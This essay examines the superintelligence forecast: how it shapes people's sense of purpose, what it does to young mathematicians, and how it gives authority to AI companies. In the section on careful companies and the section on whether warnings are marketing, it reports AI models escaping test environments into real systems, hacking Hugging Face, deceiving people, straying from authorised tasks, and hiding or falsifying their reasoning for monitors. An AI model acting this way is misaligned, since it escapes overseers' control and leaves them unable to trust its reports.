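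Yudkowsky eventually gave up that assumption. In January 2002, he wrote that nobody could answer the question without knowing how evolution had produced creatures that look for a meaning of life "instead of being content with their inbuilt goals", and added that the FAQ needed updating. Another LessWrong post, *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, quotes him saying that anything he wrote before about 2003 "is me as a kid".

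He abandoned his early purpose of building such a machine but kept the prediction, which he now gives as a reason to stop building. The same prediction has therefore supported two opposite purposes in his life, depending on what goals he believed the machine would have. If the prediction had failed, hardly anything would have remained of his early purpose, though he could still have wanted to find out what matters, as philosophers did long before computers.

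### Preventing the end

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying publicly that the AI industry was "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that two Anthropic employees backed him in a personal capacity. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%.

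Anyone who believes that the chance of extinction is 10% has an obvious task, which is to reduce it. There are about 8.3 billion people, so a 10% chance means 830 million deaths on average. Lowering it to 9.999% would save an average of 83,000 lives, far more than a doctor could hope to save. The premise that it would be terrible for everyone to die needs little defence.

This purpose would also make sense if the forecast were far off. If Hubinger's number is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is still 8.3 million people. If there is no danger at all, people who want to protect others can work on preventing pandemics or nuclear war instead. But switching may be hard for someone who has spent ten years believing they are among the few people who can save the world, because they would have to give up a flattering role as well as a mistaken estimate. They may also never learn that they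 were mistaken, because the world would look much the same whether they had saved it or it had never been in danger.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Coxon left Anthropic, while Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks stayed. According to Gilman, Marks explained that companies keep building because each fears that a competitor will get there first. Some people who accept this explanation may think that helping a careful company stay ahead is the best way to prevent a catastrophe, while others may think it will lead to one.

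### Nothing left that needs doing

If the danger passes and machines do all the necessary work, people still have to find something to do with their lives. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. In his book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that everything has gone well and technology can do practically anything, and asks what people would do all day.

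Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Shallow redundancy means nobody needs a job, and people could respond by learning to enjoy leisure. Deep redundancy means much of their leisure loses its point as well. People who exercise to stay healthy could take a pill that works better, and parents who read to their children might know that a machine would do it with more patience and skill.

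He offers five lines of defence. People could simply feel very good. They could have rich experiences, for example of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial purposes, like someone who climbs a mountain that has a cable car. And their lives would still be connected to other people and to traditions. If a woman's friends want a dinner that she has cooked, a robot's dinner would not be what they wanted, however good it was.

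Altman relies mostly on this last defence. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He thought a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would say that many of us have fake jobs, and he hoped that future jobs would look even more fake to us but feel important to the people doing them. He also thought people would keep one advantage over machines, because people care about other people and don't care very much about machines.

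The value premises in both texts would hold almost unchanged if the forecast failed. Lakes are good to swim in whether or not AI can do physics. Bostrom doesn't need the forecast to be true, since he uses the perfect world as a thought experiment to find out which of today's activities people value for themselves. The factual premises are shakier. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that machines built with nanotechnology would be able to make almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. The decade has three years left, and factories still make nearly everything. Even if AI makes the world as a whole richer, a translator who loses her income to it still needs some of that wealth to reach her.

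An article in The Philosophers' Magazine raises a problem for all these purposes. If nobody can see past the singularity, the world afterwards is "a perfect blank" onto which people can project whatever they hope or fear, and they cannot say whether a good or a bad outcome is more likely. Kurzweil's sixth epoch, Altman's lakes and Hubinger's 10% would then all lack support. People can still have good reason, though, to avoid a step when they have no idea where it leads.

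### Worth without usefulness

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, holds that a person's worth comes from being made in God's image and does not depend on skills or achievements. It therefore rejects the assumption that people need to be better than machines at something. The note describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, with a body, relationships and a longing for God, so a machine that outperforms people on tests has not taken their place. It also warns that people who put AI in the place of God would be worshipping their own work.

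Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. A month later he told a conference on AI that wisdom has more to do with recognising the meaning of life than with having data.

The strength of this idea of human worth is that no forecast about machines could refute it. Its religious basis will persuade only believers, but many other people accept something similar, since they don't think a baby or a very old man is worth less for being unable to work. Forecasts about machines are a bigger problem for the Church's teaching about work. The note also describes work as part of the meaning of life and a way for people to develop, so a world in which nobody needed to work would take away something the Church considers good.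 The note concludes that technology should not increasingly replace human workers.

In *The Singularity, Apparently*, Green recommends practices such as prayer, fasting and the Sabbath as ways to use technology without surrendering to it. The Sabbath is closely relevant to Bostrom's question because observant Jews have spent one day a week without productive work for well over two thousand years, filling it with meals, study, worship and company. But they have six other days for work, so their experience can't show whether people could live like this all week.

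Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, is religious too, but he rejects predictions that AI will bring heaven or hell. He told Gilman that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects the world to get slightly better, unevenly, with new problems at every step. He said paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do. He also thinks people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect, and that language was one nobody noticed at the time.

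Kelly is right that people tend to overlook outcomes between the extremes. But his argument about hindsight doesn't make the extremes less likely, since people could also fail to notice the beginning of a catastrophe. His protopia also guarantees only that there will always be problems, not that people will be needed to solve them. Mathematics will never run out of problems, but mathematicians are already discovering that this may not be enough to keep their work necessary.

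### What mathematicians want from mathematics

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Afterwards, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected ever to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

Some mathematicians reply that the purpose of mathematics was never to produce theorems. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should stop competing with machines for results and try to expand humanity's ability to understand mathematics. They want universities to judge candidates more by talks, discussions and oral examinations than by papers. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If only the truth of theorems mattered, he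 argues, society should divide its money among people, computers and planks of wood according to how many truths each can produce.

Aougab's definition can't settle the matter, because a funder who wants true theorems can buy them from a machine and call them something else. His better argument is that people need the chance to study mathematics if they are to achieve anything in it, whatever its purpose. This holds no matter what machines can do, although someone still has to fund the study.

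Three doctoral students at MIT planned a small questionnaire to ask young mathematicians in their department how they felt about AI. It spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, answered it. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) report the results.

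| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Of the respondents, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8% had decided to. People chose whether to take part, and those who were upset may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages can't be applied to young mathematicians in general. Many who doubt their future may still stay in mathematics.

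According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the respondents' most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. This seems to favour Etingof and Gerovitch, since a machine's proof leaves plenty to understand. Yet more than half said they would rather leave than spend their careers digesting proofs that AI had produced. One compared such a proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. You can check every plank and walk across safely, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there. For this person, understanding comes from working towards the proof oneself. Others doubted that anyone would fund the work of digesting AI's proofs, or expected AI to take that over too.

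Some of their distress comes from what AI has already done. One research group showed a visitor a problem they had worked on for months, and they all agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, he emailed them a complete proof written by an AI. This would have hurt them even if nobody had heard of the singularity. Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematics would have to change even if AI progress stopped today.

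Other answers depend on what respondents expect. Universities had hardly had time to change their hiring by October, so the 76.3% who thought jobs would be harder to get were making a forecast. One respondent reasoned that a university can pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, had told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession "that might not even exist". Quanta Magazine reports that they reacted with anger and frustration. A student choosing a forty-year career has to rely on some prediction, so being influenced by one isn't evidence of a mistake.

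The survey can't show how much of the lost motivation came from AI's results and how much from predictions like Ono's. To find out, researchers could compare students who have seen the same proofs but have different expectations of what AI will do in ten years. If the students were equally discouraged regardless of their expectations, predictions probably had little effect on their motivation.

### Expecting the end of the world

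Psychologists can study the effect of expecting an event more easily when the event has not happened. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues developed a measure of beliefs about the end of the world in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then tested it in a study of 1,409. The participants were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. DW reports that about one in three Americans sees the end of the world as personal and imminent.

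The questions covered how near the end is, whether people will cause it, whether God or another cosmic force will, how much control participants felt they had, and whether they thought the end would be good or bad. Participants also rated economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological dangers, and said whether they would support extreme measures against them. These measures included spending 10% of US GDP, declaring martial law and overthrowing the government, according to longform.social.

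UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and humans were causing it saw greater danger and supported more extreme action. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* adds that evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to expect a divine cause and to see the end as a step towards something better.

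Earlier researchers had suggested that people who expect the world to end care less about the future. According to UC Irvine, Billet found that people who believed the end was near tended to support action more. But he also said that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less willing to fight climate change or have children. These could both be true if fear moves people to act while they think they can succeed, but discourages them once they think they can't.

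Beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variance in how severe people thought the dangers were. That is a lot for one set of beliefs in a study like this, but it doesn't show that the beliefs came first. Anxious people may both expect the end and find every danger severe. *Many fear the worst for humanity*, the University of Wollongong's account of an earlier study, reports that the researchers suspected people who rated such risks highly were often expressing a general loss of faith in progress and had not weighed particular threats.

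Billet and his colleagues did not study belief in superintelligence separately, so applying their results to it takes some guesswork. Coxon's warning resembles the belief that people are causing the end, and those who held that belief tended to support action that required sacrifice. Kurzweil's six epochs are closer to the belief that something larger than people is bringing about a good ending, and people in the study who trusted in divine control were less willing to make sacrifices for prevention. If the same pattern holds for AI, two people who both expect superintelligence by 2030 could disagree about regulating it because only one of them thinks people control how it turns out.

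## How predicting superintelligence gives authority

If people can influence how superintelligence turns out, someone has to decide what to do, and the people who predicted it are an obvious choice. Authority comes in degrees. If villagers accept a geologist's warning about a volcano, they believe her. If the mayor evacuates the village on her word, without looking at the measurements, he defers to her. If the law lets her close the roads herself, she decides. A good record of predicting eruptions is a reason to believe her and often to defer to her, but it doesn't qualify her to decide who should pay for rehousing the villagers.

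Those who predict superintelligence have already received some deference. In May 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Altman both signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards governing AI worldwide. He said the developers themselves were sounding the alarm most loudly, and that "we must take those warnings seriously". Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the shared view of experts, when experts disagree even about whether AGI would transform society.

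### Visions that put someone in charge

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, define sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. Many people share such a vision, institutions back it, and leaders keep presenting it in public. The vision also settles who should run the technology. South Korea's governments, for example, presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. Citizens who accepted this had little reason to ask whether the country needed reactors, and would naturally leave the details to the engineers and officials who built them.

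Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for an earlier stage, when a small group close to a new technology describes the future it expects and tries to persuade everyone else. The group claims to know which futures are possible and which are desirable. If it persuades them, its vision becomes an imaginary.

Superintelligence seems to be somewhere in between. *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's explanation of its first television advertisement, which aired during the Super Bowl, takes its title from Altman's phrase. This shows only that a company adopted its chief executive's slogan. The US government's decision in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence" suggests wider acceptance. But an imaginary needs a future that people want, and many people who expect superintelligence dread it.

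### Four moves in two essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found the same four rhetorical moves in two essays in which the heads of rival AI companies present their visions of the future. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "The Intelligence Age", which is about a thousand words long, in September 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long, that October. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could help defeat most diseases within five to ten years.

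| Move | What the author does | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Rejects the role of prophet, then makes enormous predictions | "It will not be an entirely positive story" | Dislikes leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" |
| Teleological naturalization | Presents AI as the next step on a journey humanity was already making | "the path to the Intelligence Age" | "this is where humanity was already headed" |
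| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a problem, then fits it into an optimistic story | "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" | Risks are "the only thing standing between us and" a good future |
| Implicit indispensability | Describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like his own | "If we don't build enough infrastructure, AI will be a very limited resource" | Success needs "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments" |

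Barkett is most convincing about history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and puts the Intelligence Age next, as if nobody had chosen it. He reduces decades of disputed research and expensive bets to "deep learning worked". Barkett also notices that neither man discusses competitors, revenue or investors, so someone who reads only these essays could forget that both run businesses.

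Barkett is less convincing about self-exemption in Altman's essay. His evidence is the sentence about a story that is not entirely positive, in which Altman admits risk but doesn't disown prophecy. That sentence belongs under qualified acknowledgment, so the two essays clearly share only three moves. Barkett also calls it Altman's single concession to risk, but Altman discusses lost jobs too. He also warned that AI could become a resource "that wars get fought over", as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted.

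Amodei hedges more than Barkett allows. Barkett reads Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, as a prediction that liberal democracy will triumph permanently. Amodei wrote only that a successful strategy by the democracies "could optimistically lead to" this, and that such a triumph was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". More importantly, Barkett says that real hedging would narrow the predictions that follow, and Amodei's does, since he rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days because factories and experiments on living things take time.

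Barkett's main argument is that rivals have good reasons to sound different, so if they sound alike, the cause is probably the position they share. A company that builds a risky technology under few rules needs to explain why it should be the one building it. This is plausible, but the two men may also sound alike because Amodei worked at OpenAI before he and others left to found Anthropic, and because they wrote within weeks of each other. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may be part of the explanation. He could test his own explanation by reading essays from people in other positions. If the head of a cancer charity seeking donations also disclaims grand ambitions, promises a historic breakthrough and describes a cure that only well-funded laboratories can find, the four moves reveal little about AI companies in particular.

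Barkett's study is one reader's interpretation of two texts. It contains no evidence about audiences, as Barkett acknowledges, so it can show how two executives sought authority but not whether anyone gave it to them. Early readers of Altman's essay reacted in different ways. McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, was excited by it but objected to Altman's claim that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable, writing that this would depend on where the lamplighter lived. The artist Ben Grosser (2024), in *The Intelligence Age Altman Redacted by Grosser*, blacked out most of the essay and left "more", "scale" and "mostly a tool for rich people" visible.

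### Would it come whoever builds it?

Neither essay sets out a formal argument for its author's authority, but the four moves support one that people at AI companies often make:

1. Superintelligence is coming, whoever builds it.
2. It is dangerous in careless hands.
3. We are the careful ones.
4. So we should build it, and governments should listen to us about its rules.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that the development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" because market forces drive it. He added that people's actions could greatly change the risks. If he is right on both points, careful builders are very important, because they can influence how well AI goes even though nobody can choose whether it comes.

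The inevitability claim is that superintelligence will come whatever any one person, company or country decides. This can be true even if people could prevent superintelligence by acting together. Suppose five companies each have an independent 50% chance of building it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one company gives up, the chance falls only to 94%, so that company can truthfully say that its decision hardly matters. Each of the five can say this, even though none of them would build superintelligence if they all stopped.

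Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none raced. According to Fudan University, Anthropic likewise argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the leading companies in several countries would have to stop together and be able to check on one another. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI down. Anyone who signed because they thought such an effort could work cannot also believe that the present pace is inevitable.

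Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build AI safely. The last two explain why he doesn't want a pause, but not why one would be infeasible. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China, and would resume, slowly, only if the negotiations failed. Knowing how to train a model does little to settle their disagreement, which is about what governments can achieve.

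Amodei's 2024 essay even contains some evidence against inevitability. He observed that people usually adopt new technology when the choice is individual, but that societies have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, through "collective political decisions". AI may be harder to hold back, since software is easier to copy than a reactor. But training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

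Fisher and Severini argue that people who call AI's transformation of society inevitable rely more on a view of history than on technical knowledge. They trace this view to Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than how it would happen. Ten years later he added competition to his reasons, arguing that people would do anything to be the first to build a superintelligent machine. Bostrom, more cautiously, thought a similar transformation likely if present trends continued and superintelligence was technically possible. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in the transformation is itself a reason to race.

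They probably underrate technical evidence. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic helped move Lifland's predicted dates by years, whereas new measurements would change few minds if the disagreement were mainly about history. However, those measurements are about how soon AI will be able to do certain things, and they cannot show that no government could delay it.

### Who counts as an expert

Political leaders who want to know whether superintelligence is coming often ask what Fisher and Severini call the AI expert community, a mixture of computer scientists, company leaders and think-tank researchers. Relying on this group has a weakness similar to that of surveys of AI researchers, which sample people who chose to work on AI. Suppose 500 students expect AGI soon and 500 don't. If 20% of the believers but only 5% of the doubters go into AI research, the field will have 100 believers and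 25 doubters. A survey would then find that 80% of experts expect AGI soon, even if they had learned nothing that the other students didn't know.

The gap Armstrong found between people working on AGI and other AI researchers is some sign of this selection effect. The effect is a reason to give less weight to the number of experts who agree, but it does not change the quality of their arguments. Believers may also have entered the field because they had noticed something real. AI experts' recent forecasts have, after all, been more accurate than those of superforecasters, who have no special reason to believe in AGI.

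Fisher and Severini want a wider idea of expertise, and they have a good case, because the inevitability claim combines several questions. Engineers can best judge whether the next model will be able to do AI research, but arms control experts know more about whether rival countries can verify a pause. Hinton himself has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in mood than in technical judgement, and that he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed".

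### The careful ones

The evidence that advanced AI can be dangerous became much stronger in the summer of 2026. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies call themselves careful, so the incidents also weaken the claim that the danger comes from careless people.

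Being careful also helps only if somebody knows what to do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that the companies' unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote out a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think this can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. If the doubters are right, even the most careful company would be unable to control its models.

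Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described how competition could weaken a company's good intentions. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. But he expected that a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners", and he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. A company can thus use its rivals' carelessness to justify relaxing its own precautions slightly.

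### Are the warnings marketing?

Harsher critics say the companies don't mean what they say about danger. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who warn of all-powerful AI exaggerate its abilities just as its promoters do, which helps companies sell it. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires use visions of the far future to justify their power. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that people in policy circles often treat talk of AGI as "a marketing ploy". The charge of exaggeration looks weaker now that AI has proved famous theorems and broken into real companies, but companies can still use accurate warnings to advertise their products.

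The charge could mean that executives are lying, that they believe the warnings but repeat them because doing so is good for business, or that they have come to believe something convenient. Sacrifices are good evidence against lying, since a liar has little reason to tell a lie that loses more than it gains. They are weaker evidence against convenient belief, because people make sacrifices for convenient beliefs too.

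Sincerity best explains Coxon's resignation. He left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had accused OpenAI as well. He did gain an audience, as his post got more than 115 million views. He also insisted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Giving up the shares shows that he meant this, but he cannot prove what his former bosses believe.

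Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Saying that its product may be extraordinarily powerful would have been good advertising for those shares, but admitting that it doesn't know how to control the product would be a strange way to sell them.

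Either sincerity or self-interest could explain OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A company that feared for humanity would hold back such a model, but so would one that feared angry customers and lawsuits. Either motive could also explain the pause in training that Altman said OpenAI had to make in July, after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

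Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest alone. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But one purpose of the delay was to protect the model from theft, which any company would want. The benefit to the public may also be small, since Lifland's group estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

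The fears employees described to Mills in November are mostly consistent with sincerity. People who speak anonymously gain no fame, and a report that a company's best models may be too dangerous to release could reduce its sales. But calling a model "too powerful to release" also flatters the company, and outsiders cannot check the motives of unnamed sources, some of whom probably own shares. Many of these employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If they are right, staff and leaders may want different things, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the company" is sincere.

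Other facts are easier to explain by self-interest. Both companies have kept building more powerful models while warning about them. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's proposal for a global way to slow AI down was genuine, saying that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports a similar objection to the employees' petition, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The prisoner's dilemma partly answers this objection, because a company that honestly wanted everyone to slow down would also ask for a rule that bound its rivals. But it doesn't explain why such a company would go as fast as it can while waiting for the rule.

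These facts are strong evidence against the theory that the warnings are lies, but much weaker evidence against the theory that they are convenient beliefs. Amodei may sincerely think that the world will be safer if Anthropic leads, and he would also become richer and more powerful if it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that all will go well if everyone does their job. People often don't argue for a belief that suits them, because nobody around them asks them to.

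### Building it and writing the rules

Even if a company is sincere and careful, it doesn't follow that it should build superintelligence. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless company's a 20% chance. If only careless companies compete, the risk is 20%. If a careful one joins and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk falls to about 16.7%. But its entry may also make every company hurry. If that raises each company's risk by a fifth, the overall risk is 20% again, no lower than if the careful company had stayed out.

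These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's founders faced a real version of this choice when they left OpenAI in 2021 and started a competitor. They may have made AI safer if other companies copied their precautions, or more dangerous if others sped up to beat them. The founders' own judgement on this deserves some suspicion, because they had much to gain from deciding that the world needed their company.

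The companies have a better claim to be heard on the rules. They know things about their models that nobody else does, and lawmakers who ignored them would probably write bad laws. Amodei also thinks that governments are too slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. This is a good reason for governments to hurry, and perhaps to hire more people who understand AI, but it doesn't justify leaving decisions to the companies. OpenAI accepts part of this point in principle, since it has written that "no one company or oligopoly should determine or control the economy".

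The investor Marc Andreessen suspects that some executives who warn about AI want rules that would protect them from new competitors. He thinks such rules would create a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors". Whether his suspicion is fair depends on the rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz sorts into five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the access of employees, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Expensive audits could keep small companies out unless the law exempted them. A speed limit on self-improvement would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Amodei's own, because they are closest to achieving it. Outside evaluators would reduce the companies' authority, because outsiders could see what they now have to take on trust.

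Barkett wants settings in which AI companies have to acknowledge their own interests and can't speak only for humanity. Anthropic entered one when it sold shares to the public this autumn, because a listed company has to tell investors about its competitors and business risks. But investors mainly want to know about risks to their money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the public needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just occasional decisions to slow down. If outsiders could verify the pace, governments could use what the companies know without guessing whether the companies' leaders are sincere.

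## Who tells the story and who is left out

The heads of the AI companies got much of their story from a small circle of novelists, philosophers and donors, many of whom knew one another. Grants, investments and the participants' statements document some of these links. For other links, we know only that one person had met or read another, so we can only guess whether one influenced the other.

### From a mailing list to the laboratories

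Vinge first spread the idea through fiction. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped forward in time find the Earth empty and wonder whether everyone else disappeared in a singularity. Two years later, Max More and Tom Bell started *Extropy*, a California magazine for people who wanted technology to end ageing and expand the mind. Its readers called themselves Extropians, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote to their mailing list. In 1998 Hanson collected a debate about Vinge's singularity, with comments from Bostrom and More and a reply from Vinge, so the link between the novelist and the philosophers is well documented.

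Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The investor Peter Thiel later became a major donor and backed the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in 2006. The summits brought together people who wanted to build AGI and people who could fund it. Legg had already won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch for his work on machine superintelligence when he and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), they used the summit to approach Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors.

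The summit helped DeepMind find money, but it probably didn't give the founders their aim. Legg had worked on general AI at a start-up years earlier, and Hassabis had been programming AI for computer games since his teens.

The order of events suggests that writing about superintelligence influenced the founding of OpenAI. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. In February 2015 Altman praised the book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion from a group that included Thiel. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funded. He was partly teasing a man who wants such companies closed, so he may have exaggerated, but his account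 fits the other evidence.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, also provided funds. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger of superintelligence, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

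Kurzweil's more optimistic version of the singularity spread separately. In 2008, he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, on a NASA site in Silicon Valley and with support from Google, to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies. Singularity University took over the Singularity Summit in 2012, the same month that Google hired Kurzweil. Google's support and its hiring of Kurzweil show that it was comfortable with him, but any effect of his predictions on its AI research is only an inference.

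This network plausibly explains why several of the companies that built today's language models announced AGI as their goal, and why their founders talked about extinction from the start. It does not explain modern AI itself. Hinton and others had worked on neural networks for decades for different reasons, and Google's researchers published the design behind these models in 2017 independently of any summit, so somebody would probably have built them without the network.

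The people in this history are nearly all men, and most of them worked in the United States or Britain. Fiction has a similar bias. Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney examined 142 influential films about AI made between 1920 and 2020 and found that nine of the 116 AI scientists and engineers in them were women.

### One ideology or several?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that this network shares an ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the name:

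- transhumanism, which wants to improve human beings through technology
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which hopes that intelligence will spread through the universe
- rationalism, meaning the online community around Yudkowsky's writing
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future

Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, donors and institutions, and that they descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They also argue that the movements lead people to build systems with no defined purpose, in the hope of a utopia that will justify present harms. In their view, nobody can test such systems for safety the way an engineer tests a bridge.

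The history of the laboratories strongly supports the claim about members and donors. Bostrom, for one, was an Extropian, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and wrote some of the papers longtermists rely on most.

The claim about eugenics is partly right. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading British eugenicist. Some members of the network also ranked groups of people by intelligence. Bostrom did so in a racist message to the Extropians' list in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. But the network's descent from eugenics doesn't show what its members believe today, for the same reason that descent from Christianity doesn't discredit Kurzweil. Gebru and Torres would need evidence that eugenic beliefs still affect what the laboratories build.

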